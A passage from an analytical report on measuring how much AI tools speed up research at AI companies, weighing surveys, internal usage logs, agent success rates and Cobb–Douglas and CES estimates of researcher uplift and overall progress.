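If pay exactly matched the value of a person's work, someone with a value uplift of 1.4 would produce 1/1.4, or 71%, as much value without AI and would lose 29% of their pay. The median answer therefore fits the bottom of METR's range for value, but this may well be a coincidence. Most employees' pay doesn't fall when they get less done in a month, so they have little financial reason to pay for tools that benefit their employer. They might still pay to avoid tedious work, even if AI saved them no time. The answers also varied enormously, and some people said they would give up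 more than their whole salary. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations, checked only some of the estimates, and considers the result weak evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, includes a survey of 101 people on how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which describes the survey, the median answer was 40%. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would be as productive as the full team without agents, the agents make each remaining person as productive as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, people. That is within METR's range for value and well below the 4x from Anthropic's poll, even though the agents of autumn 2026 were much more capable than the tools METR's respondents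 used.

The 1.67 may be too high or too low. It overstates the agents' contribution if people imagined losing their least productive colleagues, or thought that a smaller team would waste less time on coordination. Some may also have assumed that they could fall back on older AI if they lost the frontier agents, in which case the uplift over having no AI would be higher. The question is still harder to answer carelessly than one about productivity, because it makes people weigh agents against team size, which managers really have to choose.

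### Reasons to discount the answers, and to keep them

The main reason to doubt survey answers is that respondents can be badly wrong about their own speed, as METR's first trial found. METR could not test for this in its survey. It did check whether each person's answers were consistent, and removed ten of the original 359 respondents for a pattern of poor or contradictory answers. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. But someone who is too optimistic about AI will probably be so on every question, so these checks are better at finding careless respondents than mistaken ones.

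The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. METR found its participants through GitHub (a site where developers share code), academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have drawn in some who were less interested in the subject. Anthropic's respondents helped build the product they were rating, and some of its polls had very few respondents.

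Surveys have generally produced higher estimates of AI speedup than experiments, but this comparison exaggerates the surveys' error. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were better. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that recorded both believed and measured speedup for the same people on the same tasks.

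Anthropic gives a reason to think its staff were less mistaken than those developers. The conditions that seemed to slow the developers down, such as large, complicated projects and unwritten knowledge, closely match the tasks that Anthropic's staff said they did not hand to Claude. The staff's reported gains might therefore reflect skill in deciding what to delegate. This is plausible, but the developers in the trial were also free to work without AI on any task, and they used it on most of them. People may learn with practice when not to use AI, in which case the argument would be stronger for later surveys than for early ones.

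Surveys remain useful despite their errors, because the alternatives also have gaps. A company can repeat surveys often without disrupting anyone's work. They can also pick up changes that an uplift figure would not show. The Rundown AI reports that researchers in OpenAI's interviews criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to generate important insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If accurate, this is evidence that AI had begun to contribute to a stage of research that only people had done before, which bears more directly on automation than a rise in uplift from 2x to 3x would.

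Changes over time may also be more reliable than any single figure. If people always overstate their gain by the same factor, that factor cancels out when one year's answer is divided by another's. But the bias may change. If people overstate their gain by a factor of 1.2 one year and 1.5 the next, perhaps because they can no longer remember what working without AI was like, a true increase of 23% would look like one of 54%. Comparing survey answers with an outside measure at each date would help detect this.

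METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic combined employee surveys, interviews with roughly 15 employees, and data on model performance, computing power and staffing (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Better questions

METR's main advice to AI companies is to ask about value instead of speed and to define value carefully. It also recommends surveying enough people, and asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they are closer to deciding whether AI tools are worth the money. The manager of an alignment team could compare what her team finished this quarter with what it finished in earlier quarters, and would have less reason to overrate any one person's way of working. But she might see less of the time her researchers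 spend fixing what agents produce, so it would make sense to survey both managers and researchers.

METR would also shorten its survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. To give respondents a reason to think harder about the salary question, which asks what payment they would need to go without AI for a month, METR would actually take away some people's access after they answered. METR suggests asking employers the same question, because they receive most of the benefit, and asking employees about other tools they use at work. If people demanded nearly as much to give up their calendar software, their answer about AI would be weak evidence of its effect on research.

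METR wants to run the same survey inside major AI companies and to repeat it with the same participants. A repeat in March 2027 would show whether people who forecast a 2.5x gain went on to report one. It would not show whether the gain was real, but a large forecasting error in either direction would indicate how much to trust their later forecasts.

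## What company logs show: code, experiments and delegated tasks

AI companies also keep records of the work itself, such as the code their engineers merge (add to the shared codebase), the experiments they run and the tasks they give to agents. These logs don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover most of a company's researchers instead of the few who answer a survey. But most logs measure activity, which can rise because research is going faster or because each line of code or hour of agent time takes less effort or money to produce.

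### Code merged per engineer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before a preview of Claude Code was released in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The baseline for the eightfold figure is 2021–2025 in Anthropic's introduction, 2021–2024 in Kwa, and 2024 in the passage where Anthropic presents the data. The last two are equivalent because lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. The number of lines began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, so 2021–2025 is probably loose wording.

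The 80% and the eightfold rise are largely the same fact. If engineers still typed as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest of an eightfold total, Claude's share would be 7/8, or 87.5%. This fits Anthropic's figure, which is probably too low because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as not Claude's. The share also becomes less informative as it rises. With the same amount of human typing, doubling total output from ten to twenty times the 2024 level would raise Claude's share only from 90% to 95%.

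Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the overstatement may come from code that is longer than necessary. If all of Anthropic's new code were 47% longer than necessary, matching the (uncertain) increase in METR's first trial, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 5.4-fold.

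Another reason is that people merge code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic mentions a similar surge outside the company. GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026 it was on course for 14 billion a year, though it's very unlikely that the world's programmers had become 14 times as productive.

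Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers respond by reading less closely, the count of merged code will also rise, but more of that code will be bad. The company now also has Claude review every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Staff disagree somewhat about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

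One of Anthropic's examples includes a measured result as well as an amount of code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but the four-year estimate overstates their value. Anthropic says the work would not have happened otherwise, so nobody had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

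Kwa's estimate of what the eightfold rise means for research assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as those written before 2025. All the problems above are reasons to doubt this.

### Agent use and running time

OpenAI published two accounts of its researchers' use of agents, in September and November 2026. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. It values agent use at the API prices outside customers would pay, and treats eight hours of running time as one agent workday.

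| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use per researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per researcher's workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The August figures come from OpenAI's September report. The October dollar values come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the running time comes from The Rundown AI. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than OpenAI's researchers worked. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the dollar values, and the trend matches the rise in the table.

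An agent's running time does not measure its output. Six hours spent on an approach that fails add as much to the total as six hours on one that works, and a slow agent adds more than a fast one for the same task. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. If a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer, she has used four times the agent time for one result. This may be a good use of agents, but it doesn't make her four times as productive.

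Dollar values are also hard to interpret. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that they can rise because researchers do more, because they switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them behave differently. The table suggests that greater activity was only part of the cause, since median spending nearly quadrupled while running time less than doubled. (The comparison is rough because the spending figure is a median and the running time an average.) A fall in the price of agents would lower the dollar figure, but it would also encourage people to delegate tasks that had not been worth delegating before, so running time would rise faster than the value of the work.

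The amount of text that agents generate has grown even faster. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Over the same period, the number rose 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. Legal staff presumably didn't do 13 times as much legal work, so the researchers' figure shouldn't be read as a gain in research either.

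These logs are still good evidence that researchers have changed how they work, but the change is uneven. The heaviest tenth of users get through about ten times as much as the median researcher, so the average of 5.7 agent workdays may reflect a minority who run many agents, while most researchers run far fewer.

### Experiments and requests for help

Experiments are closer to research than lines of code are. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers with more computing power would run more experiments even without agents.

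The count also gives every experiment equal weight. If an alignment researcher trains a lie-detecting probe and then repeats the training with twenty random starting points, the repeats add twenty experiments, but she may learn only that the first result was stable. In the same August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. A run on an older model counts the same as one on Astra, so the number of experiments could reach a record while researchers did less of the work they most wanted to do.

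Requests for help may be a more reliable sign. OpenAI researchers have been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as the company knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held troubleshooting office hours saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them, though Fortune (2026) reported that several had stopped. People ask for help because they are stuck, so the trend suggests that agents now solve problems that used to take up a colleague's time. Questions would also fall if agents gave wrong answers that nobody noticed, but broken infrastructure usually stays visibly broken until someone fixes it.

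OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's classification of research stages: deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of output. That share understates planning's importance, since planning doesn't take many words, but there is little sign here that agents were choosing the research.

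### Success on delegated tasks

A success rate at least distinguishes agents that finish the job from agents that just run for a long time. OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

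The hours are estimates of how long a person would need. Fortune misread them in September as the time the agents took. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether the agent succeeded in each session. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably excludes a lot of research. Repairing a crashed training job is clearly a success, but it may take months to find out whether an agent's test cases for a lie detector are any good. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

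Success rates depend heavily on whether help is allowed. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. For example, if 60 tasks in 100 succeed but 35 of those need a person to step in, the success rate is 60% with help and 25% without it. The rate without help is closer to a measure of automation, but the rate with help is relevant to uplift, since a researcher who corrects an agent twice may still save most of a day.

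In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. Both statements can be true, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

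The success rates are also lower than time horizons would suggest. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded less than 50% of the time on delegated tasks of two to four hours. The models differ, but the gap probably has more to do with the tasks. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way to score the result, while a researcher's request may depend on things she never wrote down.

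OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The overall success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks people delegate. If these were the only two kinds of task and agents never improved at either, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of all tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

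Something like this may have contributed to the real increase, since monitoring was one of the categories that grew most between January and August. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Tracking success on a fixed mix of task types would remove much of this uncertainty.

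Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude Code sessions, which it groups by difficulty. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. So the rate would rise if Claude made fewer mistakes, but also if users read the code less closely and caught fewer of them. In Anthropic's best example, the result was easy to check. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two or three days.

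### The share of research that Claude leads

Success rates on delegated tasks leave out the work that researchers don't delegate. If a team delegates a tenth of its work to agents and they complete half of that, the agents are doing 5% of the team's work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to cover all of the company's AI research and development. It reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

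The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, which means that it can complete most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale:

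1. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

Anthropic then weighted the tasks by human working time. None of the work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at the level of collaboration or above.

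Weighting tasks by time stops thousands of trivial ones from dominating the index, but it also gives little weight to important decisions that take little time. Suppose an alignment researcher spends two hours deciding what her probe should count as a lie and 38 hours on code, experiments and tables. If Claude led those 38 hours, it would have led 95% of the project by time, even though she made the decision the result depends on.

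The index also depends on which hours are used as weights. If tasks are weighted by the hours a person would need without AI, jobs like the 800 bug fixes count as years of work, and the share that Claude leads can grow because the company has found more for Claude to do. If they are weighted by the hours people still spend, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index will understate automation. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure for a similar reason: having AI changes what work a company does.

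The cut-off for "leads" can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. If "most of a task" means more than half, the share of work that Claude led would jump from 0% to 100%. The real rise need not have happened this way, but over 90% of the work was already at collaboration or above, so many tasks may have been close to the cut-off. Publishing the monthly share at every level would show whether they were.

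Claude both investigates and rates the work, which is another source of error. Using a separate model for the rating helps if the first one makes a random mistake, but two Claude models may well share a tendency to overrate Claude's contribution. As with the surveys, this bias would distort the trend mainly if it changed, for instance if a newer rater gave higher ratings than the old one for the same work. Anthropic could test for this by having the same model rate February's and August's work, and by choosing a random sample of tasks and asking the people who did them to rate them too.

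The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be entirely an artefact, especially as OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled over about the same months. The exact level is much less certain. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures, but access may not settle how to interpret them. METR saw a lot of unpublished evidence when it assessed Anthropic that autumn, and reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

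### Time savings estimated from transcripts

None of these logs shows what people would have done without AI. One way to fill this gap is to have a model read the record of a session and estimate how long the task would have taken by hand. In an early example, Anthropic had Claude do this for 100,000 conversations with its chatbot. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup. These were ordinary users rather than researchers, and the conversations don't show how long they spent checking or correcting the answers afterwards.

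METR (2026) used this method to analyze its own staff's Claude Code transcripts from January 2026. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI tools, and METR divided this estimate by the time people actually spent. If the model estimated six hours and the person spent one, the time savings factor was 6. The factors for the seven people in the study ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

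METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The factors cover only tasks on which people used Claude Code, including some that nobody would have done by hand.

METR's analysis has an important advantage over the companies' logs because it divides by human time. Four agents running for a day add four workdays to OpenAI's total even if they achieve nothing, but they raise METR's factor only if the work they finish would have taken a person longer than it took to instruct them. The factor also differed almost ninefold among seven people at one organisation who used the same tool in the same month, so a company's average could change a lot when a few heavy users join or leave.

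The weakest part is the model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. To depend less on any one model, Epoch AI's analysis of 7,524 Codex pull requests uses the median estimate of human hours from three models, each from a different company. All three models are given the description, the size of the change and a sample of the code, so they could all overestimate the time needed for long code that was quick to write. Comparing their estimates with real times would be a better test. METR's first trial recorded how long developers took on 110 tasks without AI, and a model that couldn't predict those times would be unreliable for estimating how much time AI saves.

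## From faster coding to more research per researcher

The second premise is that gains on individual tasks speed up research as a whole. By mid-2026 Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per person as before 2025, but research also requires ideas, experimental designs and people to interpret the results. In a note for METR, Kwa estimates the effect of an eightfold rise in code using a production function, a formula economists use to calculate output from a combination of inputs. His inputs are code and the rest of a researcher's work. He concludes that coding agents alone had probably raised researcher uplift at Anthropic above 2.

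### What eight times the code implies

Kwa starts with the Cobb–Douglas formula, which here is

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and other work stays the same, the ratio of new output to old is

[(M × C)^β × O^(1−β)] / [C^β × O^(1−β)] = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.83. In this formula, the best way to divide the week doesn't depend on how fast coding is, so the researcher keeps spending half her time on other work. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help her with that work, so the amount she gets done stays the same.

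The result depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. An alignment researcher who used to spend a third of her time coding would have an uplift of 8^(1/3), or 2, from the same rise in code. But assuming that AI helps only with coding is pessimistic. If it made other work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22.

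Cobb–Douglas also fixes how easily code can make up for a shortage of other work. The more general CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution") leaves this open:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the time needed to write code falls by 1% relative to other work, a researcher who divides her time well will produce about σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas. Code and other work are complements (like left and right shoes) when σ is below 1, and substitutes (like butter and margarine) when σ is above 1.

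Nobody knows σ for AI research either, but it turns out to make little difference to the estimate. These are three of the cases Kwa calculated, all with an eightfold rise in code:

| σ | Coding speed, compared with no AI | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. They could then have produced eight times the code only if coding had become about 23 times as fast, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers will spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup would explain the extra code. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases. By contrast, if we knew only that researchers coded eight times as fast, uplift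 could be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 or 4.5 with σ at 2. This is why Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding.

The close agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the logarithm of uplift changes with σ at a rate of

β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.39. At M = 8 it is 0.08, so raising σ by one would raise uplift by about 2%. If code output rose thirtyfold, the formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. The method therefore becomes less precise as the amount of code grows, which is a drawback for an early warning. Kwa fitted an exponential trend and put the rise in code output at more than tenfold by the end of June 2026.

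### When code and other work go together in fixed proportion

In the limiting case, σ is zero and each piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code. Suppose our researcher used to spend half her week coding tests of a lie-detecting probe and the other half designing them and reading the results. If coding became instant, she could spend the whole week designing and reading, and get through twice as many tests, which would need only twice as much code. In general, code output can rise by at most a factor of 1/(1−β), which is 2 when β is 0.5.

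Kwa takes the eightfold rise as proof that this case doesn't apply. He also thinks σ is at least 0.5, because lower values require implausible behaviour. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to write code 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time coding.

This reasoning assumes that researchers write only as much code as their research can use. If they write more, their research could still require code and other work in fixed proportion. Code output could then rise eightfold with three quarters of it surplus, and the uplift would be no more than 2. Kwa suggests measuring how Anthropic's staff divide their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is probably close to 1. This measurement would narrow down σ, but it wouldn't show whether the code was useful.

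### Longer code and less useful code

To estimate how much of the rise in code is wordiness, Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's first trial who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, which lowers the Cobb–Douglas uplift from 2.83 to 2.1.

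Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the line count by much more than a factor of two. Lines of code per person were 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and newer models did not seem much wordier than older ones. Even if the first 2.5-fold rise was all padding, the later growth was 3.2-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.8. But he concedes that the padding could get worse if researchers produce so much code that they stop reading it.

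AI also speeds up some kinds of code more than others. Kwa distinguishes low-stakes code, such as a script for a quick plot, from high-stakes code, such as changes to a large training run. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. If 90% of coding time before AI went to low-stakes code, researchers would write low-stakes code 9.4 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.1 times as fast. The number of lines would rise eightfold but the value of the code only about 5.4-fold, for an uplift of 2.33. Across the shares of low-stakes code that Kwa finds plausible, uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08.

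Some of the new code does things that nobody much needed, so it can be worth little even if it is well written. At METR, people have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that good organisations hold developers responsible for the code they submit, so its quality would have to have fallen a long way for most of it to be worth little. That objection doesn't consider whether the code was needed.

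Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that when people take on work only because AI has made it faster, the time saved can overstate the work's value without limit. One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also shortened the work, but not enough for him to bother. Suppose an app would have taken him 200 hours by hand, 10 hours with the earlier tools and 2 hours with the new one. He was unwilling to spend 10 hours on the app but willing to spend 2, so it is worth between 2 and 10 hours of his time. AI has saved him 198 hours compared with building it by hand, but he is better off by 8 hours at most. Cunningham and Whitfill think this may help explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

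The same logic gives barely useful code a minimum value. According to Kwa, most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25x on such code. If one of them chooses well and spends an hour on it instead of on core code, the result must be worth at least as much to her as an hour of core coding. For her, then, barely useful code that would take an hour to write by hand is worth at least 1/25 of an hour of core coding.

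Kwa acknowledges that researchers may code more because it has become fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages them to use AI. He expects this problem to grow with uplift, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor. It also affects the models more deeply than the other problems do, because every model assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

After these discounts, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, most specifically Nate Rush. He finds an uplift of 2 for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush is also less sure whom the average covers. Anthropic divides by everyone who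 has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the figure could rise because occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this unlikely.

An uplift between 1.6 and 2.5 seems a fair reading of the code data. The exact figure depends mostly on how much of the code is padding or surplus, and Anthropic could find out much more about that than outsiders can. For example, it could sample human and AI code and check how many lines it can delete from each without changing what the program does.

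### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the combined effect as

speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. A speedup of 2 needs an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa uses these figures to explain why Anthropic could say that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of 2 even if researcher uplift was well above 2.

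However, Greenblatt intended the formula only for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting capability from a given amount of computing power. He attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. He therefore estimates the overall speedup as 2/3 of the algorithmic speedup plus 1/3, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires an uplift of about 5.3 rather than 3.5.

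| Researcher uplift | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess, spring 2026) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

These estimates cover the immediate effect of more research effort and don't account for new ideas getting harder to find. They are also very sensitive to the exponents, as Greenblatt says. He finds it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labour is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. Doubling overall progress would require an uplift of 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3.

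Kwa finds even a speedup of 1.77 alarming, because computing power is growing too. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula would give 8^0.45 × 2, or about five times the research effort, and AI would account for only the factor of about two. A company that tracks only the speedup from AI could therefore miss most of the increase. However, laboratories have needed fast-growing inputs just to keep progress steady, so five times the effort would not make models improve five times as fast for long.

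Cobb–Douglas may not be the right formula for labour and computing power either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that suggests it can replace labour. The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so the two inputs looked like good substitutes. A second model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. With 27 observations and a crude assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training,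 the data are too limited to show which model is right.

The choice of formula matters more for forecasts than at present levels of uplift. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that in a CES model with complements, the pace of progress has a ceiling if computing power stays fixed, however much AI labour a company adds. If the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is twice the original pace when σ is 0.5 and 32 times when σ is 5/6, while Cobb–Douglas has no ceiling. An uplift of 4 would speed up research 1.6 times with σ at 0.5 and 2 times under Cobb–Douglas. An uplift of 30 would speed it up 1.9 times and 5.5 times, respectively. Today's speedups are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI supplied nearly all the labour.

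### The argument over a fourfold gain

In Anthropic's poll about Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a gain of about 4x, which set off a dispute over what such a gain would imply if it were real. Greenblatt wrote that if he believed Anthropic had a serial uplift of 4, his median forecast for a milestone called Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his forecast for AI matching people at AI research and development would fall from five years to 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that the models were more capable than he had thought, and much less from expecting them to speed up later progress.

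Greenblatt did not believe it and guessed 1.55 himself, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought that well-informed Anthropic staff who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's Cobb–Douglas model gives 1.55 only if useful code rose 2.4-fold, which would mean that 70% of the code people were merging was padding or surplus. That is a large share, but Rush's discounts imply almost exactly the same one. Greenblatt's guess is harder to reconcile with the roughly doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic that autumn, unless uplift had risen a great deal in the meantime or his formula gives labour too little weight.

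Part of the dispute is whether 4x means faster workers or more workers. Greenblatt considers having four times as many staff much less useful than having staff who work four times as fast, so if the people polled were thinking of extra colleagues, putting their 4x into his formula would overstate the effect on progress.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought that neither comparison was ideal. For people who worked four times as fast without AI, writing code would still take a lot of effort, so they would write less of it than people with AI do and spend the time on something else. Two companies with the same uplift could therefore be doing different work, and someone would have to judge how valuable each company's work was.

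Anthropic thought doubling overall progress would take far more uplift than Greenblatt did. It estimated roughly 40x, about ten times what it observed. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, and he understood that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, would put it at around 8x. His model gives 40x only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, a little below the lowest value he considers plausible. Anthropic may instead have thought that its poll measured something much looser than serial uplift. Greenblatt would accept that explanation, but he wanted the company to state it.

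He also criticised Anthropic's argument that, even if AI had already sped up its progress, the speedup would be due to earlier models and not the one it was assessing. If weaker models had produced a large speedup, a stronger model should produce a larger one. His criticism seems clearly right for early warning, because the pace measured today reflects the tools researchers had some months ago.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, but in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* they accept it for the sake of argument and ask whether it would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In their rough calibration, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities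 Index. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 6.5 points raise effort enough to produce the next 2.7-fold improvement at the same pace. If each point raises effort by more than that, progress accelerates.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. If researchers went from no uplift to 4x over those 16 points, each point raised uplift by about 9%, which is below the threshold. Even that overstates the gain in research, since labour is only one input. Greenblatt's formula converts a 4x uplift into about 2.1 times the research effort, or 5% a point.

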